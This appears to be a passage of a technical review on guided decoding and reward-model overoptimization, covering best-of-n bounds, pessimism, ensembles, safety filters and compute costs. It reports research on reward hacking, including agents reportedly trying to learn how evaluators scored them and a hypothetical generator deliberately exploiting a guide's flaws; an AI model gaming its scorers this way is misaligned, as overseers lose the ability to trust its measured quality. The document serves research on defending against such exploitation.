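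A guide may be weaker than its generator, but in a test by Gao and colleagues, a stronger generator did not exploit the same guide any faster. They compared generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from a higher gold reward and gained less from guidance, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between the guide's score and the gold score was almost the same for both.

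However, there were only two generator sizes, and the gold model was no larger than the bigger generator. If that generator made errors too subtle for the gold model to detect, the gold model would have scored the flawed responses as good. The result is therefore compatible with the later finding that verifiers miss more of the mistakes that strong generators make.

### A bound on the loss from best-of-n

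Gao and colleagues found their curve for particular models, whereas Huang and colleagues derive a bound for any generator and guide. The bound uses two quantities from the earlier discussion of coverage. The first is ε², the guide's mean squared error on the generator's responses. The second is the coverage coefficient C, the average of π_good(y)/π0(y) over responses from a better distribution π_good, where a large C means poor coverage.

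For rewards between 0 and 1, and once n is somewhat larger than C, the average true reward of best-of-n falls short of π_good's by at most about

C/n + √(n · ε²)

This leaves out constant factors and logarithms. The shortfall is known as regret.

The first term covers good responses that the n draws miss. If π_good makes a response more than n times as likely as the generator does, n draws will often miss it. The average of that ratio is C, so responses with a ratio above n make up at most C/n of π_good's probability, and more draws reduce this loss.

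The second term covers the guide's errors. Best-of-n can return a response only if it is among the n draws, so the probability of returning any given response is at most n times its probability under the generator. The mean squared error on the chosen response is therefore at most n · ε², and the average error is at most √n · ε. This term grows with n because selection can concentrate on the rare responses that the guide gets wrong.

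Suppose C = 5 and ε = 0.01. The sum is smallest at n = (2C/ε)^(2/3) = 1,000^(2/3) = 100:

| n | Missed good responses, C/n | Guide errors, √(n · ε²) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 400 | 0.013 | 0.200 | 0.213 |
| 2,500 | 0.002 | 0.500 | 0.502 |

With a guide ten times as accurate, the best n rises to 464 and the sum falls to 0.032. With C = 40 and the original guide, the best n is 400, but the sum doubles to 0.30. Poor coverage raises the sum because the program has to draw more responses, which gives the guide's errors more chances to affect which one it picks. A developer couldn't use the formula to find the best n in practice, because the constants are loose and nobody knows C or ε for a particular prompt.

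The bound describes the worst case. In the example of the overrated note, the mean squared error is about 0.001, so the second term is 0.32 at n = 100, but the actual loss from the bad note is only 0.09. However, Huang and colleagues prove that for any n, there are cases where best-of-n loses almost as much as the second term allows. In these cases, the guide's errors are on responses just common enough to appear in n draws.

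Best-of-n works better when every good response is about equally good, as on a test that checks only the final answer. If the generator answers correctly 20% of the time, the chance that n draws are all wrong falls exponentially with n, so the first term becomes roughly exp(−n/5). For ε = 0.01, the best n is about 27 and the sum is about 0.06. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is why, in their experiments, best-of-n with a well-chosen n performed about as well as a more cautious method they designed.

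### How much guidance the training data can support

Huang and colleagues take the guide's error as given, but that error depends on how much preference data the guide has learned from. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the best gain achievable with M preference comparisons and a KL divergence of K nats grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

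In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain over the generator can then be at most

σ · √(2 · min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

K limits the gain even when the guide is perfect. For any quantity f, the average of f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old one plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. Setting f to t times the reward minus its mean, t · (reward − mean), gives t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2 for any positive t. Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ gives a gain of at most σ√(2K). This agrees with the early part of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured, where the gain is proportional to √K.

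The limit from M arises because the guide has data on only some responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a prompt. In this model, the data contain no information about any other responses, so the guide can do no better than pick the best response it has data on. The best of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average.

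Suppose σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 10,000 comparisons. The data limit is then log 201, or 5.3 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 545 draws. The gain cannot exceed 3.3, even if guidance goes past that limit. With a million comparisons, the bound on the gain rises only to about 4.5.

Ten times as much data raises the data limit by about 2.3 nats, enough for ten times as many draws. The gain that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable depends on p√(2M) instead of 2pM, which would justify only about three times as many draws. The theory therefore gives only a range for how fast n should grow with the data.

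The law also describes a ceiling, which wouldn't by itself make quality fall. The proxy reward in the proof is the exact average true reward given the data, so a higher score always means a better response on average. With such a guide, guidance beyond the limit would neither improve quality nor reduce it. In practice, quality falls because some guides give high scores without enough evidence.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained guides of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on different numbers of comparisons, starting at 600. The generator, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each guide, they recorded the highest average gold reward over all values of n, then fitted a + b√(log M) to the results.

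With exact labels, the fit was very close, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99 (R² is the share of the variation that a formula accounts for). In a second set of runs, they added random noise that changed about a third of the labels, as might happen with human judges. R² then fell to between 0.947 and 0.963, and they did not run the largest guide with noisy labels. These are the fits for best-of-n with the smallest guide:

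| Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to √M. But for this guide they barely distinguish the proposed √(log M) law from plain log M, which fits slightly better with noisy labels. The two are hard to tell apart because √(log M) plotted against log M is almost a straight line between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, deviating by about 4% of its total rise. With exact labels, the evidence for √(log M) was clearer for the two larger guides.

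The experiment supports the broad conclusion that each tenfold increase in data brings a modest, roughly similar gain. It does not directly test the role of K, because each point uses the best n for that guide. When Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with the reweighted distribution, they got nearly the same fits, so the dependence on data is probably not specific to one selection method.

### Three routes to exploitation

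In all the best-of-n examples above, the generator is frozen and its samples don't depend on the guide, which limits the damage a flawed guide can do. An error that affects one response in a million will rarely matter at n = 100, and a developer who notices bad results can immediately lower n or replace the guide. Token guidance limits the damage less, because errors can build up along a response and the guide can steer the generator to texts it would almost never produce unaided.

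Training a generator on guided outputs removes much of this protection. Suppose that in each round a developer selects responses with best-of-10 and trains the generator to reproduce the results exactly. In the earlier example, the overrated note's share of outputs rises from 0.1% to 1% after one round, 9.5% after two, and 63% after three. Three rounds have the same effect as best-of-1,000, and because training has changed the weights, the generator keeps producing the note at the higher rate even if the developer then removes the guide.

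Gao and colleagues also trained their generators with reinforcement learning and found that gold reward similarly rose and then fell. Both the peak and the decline occurred at much higher KL divergence than with best-of-n, so the same KL divergence can correspond to very different amounts of exploitation under different methods. When they compared the methods by the guide's score instead, the curves looked more alike, and the trained generators peaked at a somewhat higher gold reward.

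The same problem occurs without a separate guide. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and two related methods, which train directly on comparisons. Models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the limit on KL divergence was loose, models often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data.

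The size of the generator mattered here. The 1-billion-parameter model declined almost immediately, while the largest one declined less, and hardly at all with one of the methods. Gao and colleagues found no such difference between their two generators, probably because they kept the guide fixed. In DPO, the model being trained also supplies the score, so a larger model also provides a better guide.

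Finally, a capable generator might work out what the guide rewards and deliberately write to suit it, whereas best-of-n and training find the guide's errors by trial. Gao and colleagues considered this possibility in 2022, but judged their own models too weak for it and warned that their formulas might fail for stronger ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in one evaluation had tried to learn how the evaluators scored it.

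Overrated responses would no longer be rare accidents if the generator deliberately exploited the guide. If it wrote one in ten of its responses to appeal to a flaw in the guide, best-of-10 would sample at least one of them 65% of the time, compared with 1% for the overrated note. The KL divergence would be at most 1.4 nats in either case. It measures only how far guidance moves the output from the generator's own distribution, which would already include these responses.

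## Methods that limit exploitation of the guide

A guide's scores alone cannot show which of the highest ones are wrong, so a remedy for exploitation must use other information or limit how strongly the scores influence decoding.

### Stopping before quality falls

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer responses. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the n at which the average true reward peaks. It needs a set of responses that have both a guide's score and a true reward. From these, the algorithm estimates Q(u), the earlier curve of average true reward by rank. Setting the derivative of the average true reward under best-of-n to zero gives

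∫ Q(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

For n = 31, the factor 1 + n log u is positive for the top 3% of ranks and negative below them. The positive and negative weights sum to zero, so the condition holds when the responses that become more likely as n increases are no better on average than those that become less likely. This happens at n = 31 in the earlier example with one overrated note in 1,000.

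The same procedure can tune λ in soft best-of-n or the Poisson mean in best-of-Poisson, which draws n at random. The Poisson mean can take any positive value, so it allows finer adjustment than a whole number of draws. But randomising n does not by itself protect against exploitation. In the experiments, the true reward under best-of-Poisson also rose and then collapsed.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested tuning on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a proxy reward that they had reversed for the highest-scoring responses. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n at roughly 50 draws or more. They then trained small reward models on a gold model's preferences, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Where the gold reward rose and then fell as guidance increased, tuning again found the peak.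 Where following the proxy reward always lowered the gold reward, the best setting was no guidance.

This method requires true rewards, which someone with a weak guide may not have. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time calibration with a stronger but more expensive judge, whose errors would then affect the chosen n. The sample also has to be large enough to contain the guide's rare mistakes. A set of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of including no overrated note, and without one, nothing in the sample would make the algorithm stop. An inaccurate count of these notes matters less. If a sample of 3,000 contained one instead of the expected three, the algorithm would suggest n = 54, which lowers the average true reward by only about 0.01.

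HedgeTune also assumes that quality has a single turning point. On the earlier curve that peaked at n = 4, dipped and then rose to 0.92, it could select the first peak.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization* limits guidance to points where the generator is uncertain about the next token. There, it uses the reward model's gradients to choose a few tokens that redirect the response. The paper reports that this method is more robust to exploitation. However, it needs access to the reward model's internals, and that model's errors can still affect which tokens are inserted.

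### Spreading the choice over several responses

Inference-Time Pessimism, by Huang and colleagues, spreads the choice over several high-scoring responses instead of always returning the top one. It multiplies each response's probability under the generator by

weight = max(0, (score − threshold) / β)

The parameter β sets how widely the method spreads its choice across responses. The program uses a sample to estimate the average weight over the generator's responses, and picks the threshold that makes this average 1.

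Suppose the generator writes five responses equally often, with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. For β = 0.2, the threshold is 0.35, and the response scored 0.9 gets a weight of 0.55/0.2 = 2.75. To sample in proportion to these weights, the program draws responses one at a time and accepts each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, which is 0.65/0.2 = 3.25 for scores up to 1.

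| Score | Weight | Accepted when drawn | Returned by pessimism | Returned by best-of-5 | Returned by best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.75 | 85% | 55% | 67% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 38% | 25% | 25% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 23% | 15% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 8% | 5% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

As the number of draws grows, best-of-n returns the top-scoring response more often, while pessimism still returns it 55% of the time. If all the scores are right, the average true reward is 0.74 under pessimism, compared with 0.90 under best-of-20. If the top-scoring response actually has a true reward of 0, the averages are 0.25 for pessimism, 0.01 for best-of-20 and 0.32 for a single unguided draw. With this β, pessimism does better than best-of-20 only if the top score has more than about a 40% chance of being wrong in this way.

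Pessimism limits exploitation of the guide by capping the weight on each response. For scores between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed 1 + 1/β, so with β = 0.2 no response becomes more than six times as likely as it was under the generator. The corresponding limit is n times for best-of-n and 148 times for the reweighted distribution with λ = 1/β = 5. Drawing more samples brings pessimism's output closer to a fixed target distribution.

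Suppose the overrated note scores 1 and the guide scores all the other responses correctly. With β = 0.02, pessimism returns the note about 1% of the time and gets an average true reward of 0.92, however many responses the program can draw. The average for best-of-1,000 was 0.37. Pessimism guarantees a minimum quality, but Huang and colleagues note that quality can still decline from an early peak before reaching that minimum.

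With a suitable β, the method's worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the lowest that any selection method can achieve. But that β depends on the guide's average error and the generator's coverage, which are usually unknown. Huang and colleagues compared best-of-8,192 with pessimism at its best β, which gave pessimism the advantage of a tuned parameter. With Phi-3-Mini as the generator and the weakest guide, pessimism's accuracy on GSM8K was 0.9% higher than that of a single draw, in relative terms, while best-of-8,192's was 5.6% lower. With the two strongest guides, best-of-8,192 was slightly ahead of pessimism. Many of the differences across the three benchmarks were not statistically significant.

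### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Pessimism treats two responses with the same score alike, even if one resembles the guide's training data and the other doesn't. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the score of unfamiliar responses. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features for typical responses. The predictor should make larger errors on text unlike its training data, so the program selects the response with the highest

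r(y) − γ · ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

where γ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose an odd response scores 2.5 with a prediction error of 3, and an ordinary one scores 1.5 with an error of 0.5. With γ = 0.5, the adjusted scores are 1.0 and 1.25, so the ordinary response wins.

Training the predictor requires no labels. Yu and colleagues used answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to the training questions of GSM8K, then selected among up to 512 answers to new questions. They used the OASST reward model. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the best n, followed by accuracy at n = 512:

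| Test | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty reduced the decline from 7.7 points to 1.5 and also raised the peak. On the other two tests, which differed from the predictor's training questions, combining the reward model with the penalty still beat using the reward model alone, but ignoring the reward model worked best. On BigBench-Hard, the decline with the combination was 7.5 points, so the penalty did not fully offset the guide's poor performance there.

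The predictor also has to be limited in size. A larger one reproduced the features more accurately, but peak accuracy on GSM8K was only about 80% with it, compared with about 82% with the smaller ones. Yu and colleagues argue that the larger predictor also predicted the features of unusual responses well, so its errors no longer identified them. When they replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, the penalty never raised peak accuracy.

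Some of the penalty's benefit may come from detecting badly formatted answers. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. A simple rule could have detected that this answer lacked the required final line. A stronger test would compare the method with best-of-n after removing every answer in the wrong format.

Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable sign of error. If only one response in 10,000 is good, good responses are unusual, and the penalty may remove them. The penalty may also miss mistakes that the generator makes often. If one in ten of the generator's responses exploits the guide, such responses will be familiar to a predictor trained on its output. The predictor therefore has to be trained on examples that the guide scores reliably, and there may be few of those if the guide is weak.

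### Combining several guides

If guides make different mistakes, averaging their scores makes it harder for a response to win by exploiting one guide's mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) traces the evidence for language models to two projects from 2023. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles (groups) of reward models reduced overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members already differed before reward-model training, but that responses could still exploit errors that all members shared.

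A short formula explains both findings. Suppose each of J guides has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The average score then has an error variance of

σ² · [1/J + (1 − 1/J) · ρ]

Averaging four guides cuts the variance to a quarter if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but does not reduce it if the errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). In one test by Afrin and Shihab, four judges reduced the variance only as much as 1.5 independent ones would have, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would reduce the variance only as much as 1.8 independent ones.

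Averaging guides has an even smaller effect on best-of-n. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, then, ignoring any constant offset in the scores, the winning score overstates quality by at most √(2v log n) on average, where v is the variance of the averaged error. Averaging four independent guides halves this bound, while averaging four guides whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 lowers it by 18%.

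Disagreement between guides measures only the errors they don't share. If three guides all give a score of 0.9 to the courteous note that never mentions the noise, there is no disagreement, even though all three scores are wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation from the guides' scores can detect such a shared error, because the same scores would also fit a note that really was that good. Detecting the error requires outside evidence of quality.

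Their largest comparison tested every combination of five judges on GSM8K, with up to 32 answers per question from a 360-million-parameter generator. Averaging all five judges' scores selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. Only 3% of the generator's answers were correct, so the result may not apply to strong generators.

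*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for the reweighted distribution. As the number of independently trained guides grows, the average true reward approaches what their common average score would achieve. This is ideal if the guides' errors average to zero, but if they share a bias, adding guides only makes the program follow that bias more precisely.

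*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows how averaging scores from several judges can fail during training. A Qwen3 generator trained on the average judgement of four models, which were the generator itself and three frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, then declined while the average score kept rising. The mix of model families did not prevent exploitation, although best-of-n with the same judges optimizes less strongly against the judges' errors than training does.

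To benefit from an ensemble, a developer needs several competent guides whose errors differ. Training the same small model five times on the same comparisons is easy, but combining the resulting models mostly removes the random errors of individual training runs.

### Setting a price on harm

Developers often want helpful answers that are also safe, and may train a separate guide for each goal. Subtracting a harm score from the reward requires a choice of how much harm should count. LARA, short for Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, derives that choice from a limit on average harm. The method comes from *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, and its combined score is

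r(y) − q · c(y)

where c is the harm score and q is the price of harm. A Lagrangian is a mathematical device that replaces a limit with a price. At the right price, the distribution that gives the best trade-off for the combined score also meets the limit.

Suppose the generator writes three answers equally often. A useful but harmful answer has a reward of 2 and a harm score of 1, a harmless answer has a reward of 1, and a refusal has a reward of 0. Let λ = 1 and limit the average harm to 0.2. With no penalty on harm, the reweighted distribution returns the harmful answer 67% of the time. With penalties of 1, 2 and 3 per unit of harm, that falls to 42%, 21% and 9%. A penalty of about 2.07 brings the average harm to the limit.

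In general, average harm falls as the weight on the harm penalty rises, at a rate equal to λ times the variance of the harm scores. A program can therefore find the weight by binary search. It needs a few calibration prompts, several responses to each and scores from both guides, but no new human labels. The calculation applies to complete responses. In token guidance, the same weight is only a heuristic because the program doesn't sample exactly from the reweighted distribution.

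In tests with 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen generators, the calibrated penalty weight was close to the value at which best-of-n began to meet the limit. With the Llama weight of 0.6, best-of-n scored as more helpful than SafeDPO, a method that trains the weights of the language model for both goals, and roughly as safe, according to separate reward and harm models. Safe RLHF, another trained method, had the best overall balance of helpfulness and safety.

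GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-n barely changed when the penalty weight went from 0 to 0.6 or 2.0. The paper attributes this to the judge not clearly separating helpfulness from safety, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73. That may be part of the reason, but the same judge rated Controlled Decoding's answers as safer as the penalty weight rose, so it could detect at least some improvements in safety. The change in best-of-n's answers may have been smaller than the other ratings suggested.

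The limit also applies only to average harm as the guide measures it. The average can be low even if a few answers are very harmful, and a harmful answer that the guide scores as harmless receives no penalty, however heavily harm is weighted.

### Unsafe responses that pass the filter

Some systems use the safety guide as a filter. They discard every response it rejects and return the highest-scoring response among the rest. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study what happens when the filter wrongly accepts a few unsafe responses. They call it safety hacking when the system returns one of these responses.

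In the simulated example, the filter accepts 39% of responses that are safe and 1% that are unsafe, and correctly rejects the other 60%. The accepted safe responses have a true reward of 0.8, and the accepted unsafe ones have a true reward of 0.2. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the safe responses and 1.0 on the unsafe ones.

With 100 draws, there are about 39 safe responses and one unsafe response, and a safe one is usually selected. With 1,000 draws, there are about 390 safe and ten unsafe responses, and the best safe score averages around 1.4 while the best unsafe score averages around 1.7. In the simulation, the share of selected responses that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192. The filter's accuracy stayed the same, but as the number of draws grew, the reward model's larger errors on unsafe responses increasingly determined which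 response was selected.

Wachi and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with real models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 responses to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, and a separate classifier stood in for the true safety judgement. With a reward model called Beaver, the share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% with one response drawn to 13.4% with 256. With another reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8% using the same responses and filter.

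At 256 draws, only 1.6% of selections were unsafe because the filter had accepted no safe alternative. In most other unsafe selections, a safe response was available but the reward model scored it lower. This happened in 11.7% of selections with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. A developer can therefore make such a system safer by changing the reward model, without improving the safety filter.

A pessimistic version of the method limits how much selection can favor unsafe responses that the filter wrongly accepted. Let κ be the unsafe share of accepted responses, and let C measure how far selection departs from a random choice among them, with C = 1 for no departure. The unsafe share of selected responses is at most κ + √((C − 1) · κ(1 − κ)). For κ = 1% and C = 2, this limit is about 11%, however many responses the program draws.

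Pessimism can make the selected responses less safe, despite the bound. With Skywork, the pessimistic version selected unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the plain version. Skywork tended to rank safe responses higher, so weakening its influence left more of the filter's mistakes in the output.

To choose between the two versions, a developer needs reliable safety labels for the accepted responses with the highest rewards. Checking a random sample of accepted responses can miss how often the system returns unsafe ones. In the simulation, about 2.5% of such a sample would be unsafe, even when the system returns an unsafe response almost every time.

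## What guided decoding costs to run

Guided decoding avoids retraining the generator, but it adds arithmetic to every answer and makes the user wait longer for text. It also requires training the guide and having enough memory for two models. These increases aren't proportional. Best-of-16 needs at least sixteen times the arithmetic of a single response, but the delay may grow much less if a program generates all sixteen in parallel.

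### Counting operations

A common approximation, which Deng and Raffel (2023) use in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, is that a model performs two operations per parameter for every token it processes. A generator with 70 billion parameters then needs 140 billion operations per token, and a guide with 7 billion needs 14 billion. These are the costs per token of the final answer, in billions of operations:

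| Method | Generator | Guide | Total | Relative to plain decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 140 | 0 | 140 | 1 |
| Guide that scores all next tokens in one pass | 140 | 14 | 154 | 1.1 |
| Guide that scores ten candidates separately | 140 | 140 | 280 | 2 |
| Best-of-16 with a guide of the same size | 2,240 | 224 | 2,464 | 17.6 |

GenARM has a guide of the one-pass kind, while ARGS scores candidates separately.

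The figure for ten candidates assumes that the guide caches its intermediate results for the text so far, so each candidate adds only one token to process. Without a cache, the guide would have to process 10 · (1 + 2 + … + 128) = 82,560 tokens for a 128-token response, instead of 1,280. Caching works only if the guide processes text strictly from left to right, because then a new token can't change the results for earlier ones. Deng and Raffel chose their reward model's design for this reason.

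They also show that guidance adds proportionally less computation when the generator is much larger than the guide. Their guide had 124 million parameters and scored 20 candidates per token. They estimate that guided decoding took 3.4 times as much computation as unguided decoding with GPT-2 Large, which needs about eight times as many operations per token as the guide, but only 1.03 times as much with the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA.

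### When tuning would have been cheaper

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass, which computes the weight updates. Tuning the 70-billion-parameter generator therefore takes about 420 billion operations per token, and training the 7-billion-parameter guide takes about 42 billion. Training the guide instead of tuning the generator on the same tokens saves about 378 billion operations per token.

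One-pass guidance then uses up 14 billion of that saving per token served, so its total compute exceeds that of tuning after 378T/14 = 27T tokens. Scoring ten candidates separately reaches that point after 2.7T tokens, and best-of-16 after 0.16T.

Suppose the training data are 60,000 comparisons, each between two 500-token responses, so T is 60 million. One-pass guidance then uses more compute overall after about 1.6 billion served tokens, or 3.2 million answers of 500 tokens. Best-of-16 does after fewer than 20,000 answers. A popular chatbot would pass both thresholds quickly, but a small company's internal assistant might never serve 3.2 million answers.

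The estimate assumes that both routes give equally good answers, and it leaves out several costs that can move the result either way:

- The guide also has to process the prompt. If every 500-token answer follows a 4,500-token prompt, the guide processes ten tokens for each one served, and the break-even for one-pass guidance falls from 27T to 2.7T.
- DPO also runs a frozen copy of the generator during training. This adds two operations per parameter per token and moves the break-even up to 37T. PPO has to generate text as well, and trains a critic.
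- A value model usually learns from the generator's own responses. If the 70-billion-parameter model has to write all T training tokens, the break-even falls to 17T.
- Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, costs more as the text gets longer. By Deng and Raffel's formula, it doubles the cost per token at about 49,000 tokens for a model with the dimensions of LLaMA 7B, and at about 98,000 for LLaMA 65B.

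Training a guide takes less GPU time than tuning the generator mainly when the guide is much smaller. For Reddit summaries, Rashid and colleagues trained a one-pass guide as large as its 1-billion-parameter generator in 70 minutes on four A40 GPUs, or 280 GPU-minutes. Tuning the generator with DPO took 150 minutes on one A40, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. Because guided decoding also adds computation to each answer, DPO used less total GPU time from the first answer onward.

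### Memory and waiting

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the 70-billion-parameter generator take up 140 gigabytes, and the guide adds 14. Proxy tuning uses two small models, one tuned and one untuned, so it adds 28. A guide as large as the generator roughly doubles the memory needed. Hu and colleagues measured an increase from 8.6 to 19.7 gigabytes for a 4-billion-parameter generator.

Parallel responses need memory too, because each has its own cache. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) could fit at most 120 complete responses at once on an 80-gigabyte GPU. Best-of-480 therefore needed four such GPUs, or four times as long on one.

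The wait for the first word depends on how much text the system must generate before it can choose between candidates. At 20 tokens per second, with a 500-token answer, token guidance can show the first word almost immediately, and guidance by 32-token blocks can show the first block after 1.6 seconds. Best-of-n shows nothing for at least 25 seconds, because it has to finish and score every candidate, including the longest.

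### Why operation counts and clock time differ

Xu and colleagues timed four methods on one RTX A6000 GPU, with 7 billion parameters in both the generator and the guide. These are the times for 128 tokens:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| GenARM | 7.28 |
| ARGS | 7.74 |
| CARDS | 87.09 |
| Transfer-Q | 130.53 |

Running times differed much less than the number of model passes would predict. When the two models are the same size, GenARM needs two passes per token and ARGS with ten candidates needs eleven, yet ARGS took only 6% longer. Transfer-Q, with ten 20-token continuations, needs about 400 passes per token, 200 times as many as GenARM, but took only 18 times as long.

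The number of sequential steps per token is a better predictor of running time. GenARM needs about two, and so does ARGS, because it can score its ten candidates in parallel. Transfer-Q needs about 22, because it can generate its ten continuations in parallel but must generate the 20 tokens in each one after another.

Scoring ten candidates together takes only slightly longer than scoring one, because the GPU spends most of its time reading the models' weights from memory and can read them once for all ten. It has to read all of a model's weights to process even one token, which is 14 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters. A GPU that reads 750 gigabytes per second and performs 100 trillion operations per second would take 4.8 seconds to read the weights of both models for 128 tokens, but only 0.04 seconds to do the arithmetic.

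This spare capacity exists only when the GPU has little else to do. A busy service processes many users' requests together, so the GPU reads the weights once for all of them, and arithmetic becomes the limit on speed. Best-of-16 might hardly delay a single user on an idle GPU, but on a busy one it uses capacity that could have produced more than sixteen other answers. The operation count is therefore a better guide to the cost of running a large service, and the number of consecutive steps to the delay for one user.

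Running time also depends on the software. In tests by Rashid and colleagues, ARGS took five to six times as long as a one-pass guide. They counted ten separate calls to the reward model per token, so their program probably scored the candidates one at a time, whereas Xu and colleagues' program probably scored them as a batch.

### Scoring all next tokens at once

Rashid and colleagues propose a guide that has the architecture of a language model but outputs a score, instead of a probability, for every possible next token. Training alternates between applying the Bradley-Terry loss to pairs of complete responses and adjusting the score of a prefix to match the highest score among its possible next tokens. The second step passes information about the best ending back to earlier prefixes. Finding the highest score takes a single run of the guide.

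These are the results for Reddit summaries by a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 generator. A separate reward model measured the average reward, which has a standard error of 0.15 to 0.18:

| Method | Generator calls per summary | Guide calls per summary | Minutes for 100 summaries | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | – | – | 2 | 0.98 |
| One-pass guide | 53 | 53 | 5 | 2.05 |
| CARDS | 305 | 33 | 17 | 1.73 |
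| Controlled Decoding | 60 | 603 | 29 | 1.15 |
| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 32 | 1.46 |
| DPO | – | – | 2 | 2.08 |

The one-pass guide was the fastest and best of the guided methods here. It matched DPO's reward, but DPO took no more time per summary than the unguided generator. On dialogue, using a guide half the generator's size cut the time for 50 responses from 5 minutes to 3, but lowered the average reward from 1.80 to 1.41. The unguided generator averaged 1.18.

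CARDS makes few calls to the guide but many to the generator, because it keeps generating new segments until one scores above a threshold. Raising this threshold from 1.04 to 8.5 increased the reward on summaries from 1.68 to 2.60 and the time from 16 to 78 minutes. On dialogue, raising it from 4.25 to 8.5 increased the time from 50 to 110 minutes without improving the reward, because a threshold that segments cannot reach only leads to more rejections.

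### Steering only at uncertain tokens

Hu and colleagues use the guide for only some of the generated tokens. They compute the entropy of the generator's next-token probabilities, −Σ p · log p, which is low when one token dominates and high when several are plausible. The guide scores the ten most likely tokens only if the entropy exceeds a threshold, which usually worked best at about 1.0. At that threshold, if "stop", "try" and "keep" have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the entropy is 1.03, so the guide would score them. If the probabilities are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the entropy is 0.23, so the next token would be chosen without the guide.

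Using entropy to choose which tokens to guide worked better than choosing them at random, by their position, or by how far back the generator's attention reached. Guiding 20% to 80% of tokens usually gave the best results. In most settings, guiding 20% was enough to match best-of-8, which Hu and colleagues describe as a fourfold reduction in computation.

That estimate compares about two passes per token with eight, and it seems to leave out some of the work on both sides. If the guide is as large as the generator, sparse guidance takes one generator pass per token, plus ten guide passes at a fifth of the tokens, which averages two per token. The guide also has to process the other tokens once, because later scores depend on them, and this adds 0.8. The total is 3.8 passes per token. Best-of-8 takes 16, eight by the generator and eight by the guide, so sparse guidance still needs only about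 a quarter as many.

For the 70-billion-parameter generator, steering at only a fifth of the tokens reduces the compute for scoring ten candidates separately from 2 times that of plain decoding to about 1.3 times. A one-pass guide does the same amount of computation either way because it must still process every token, but it can save time by processing the skipped tokens together.

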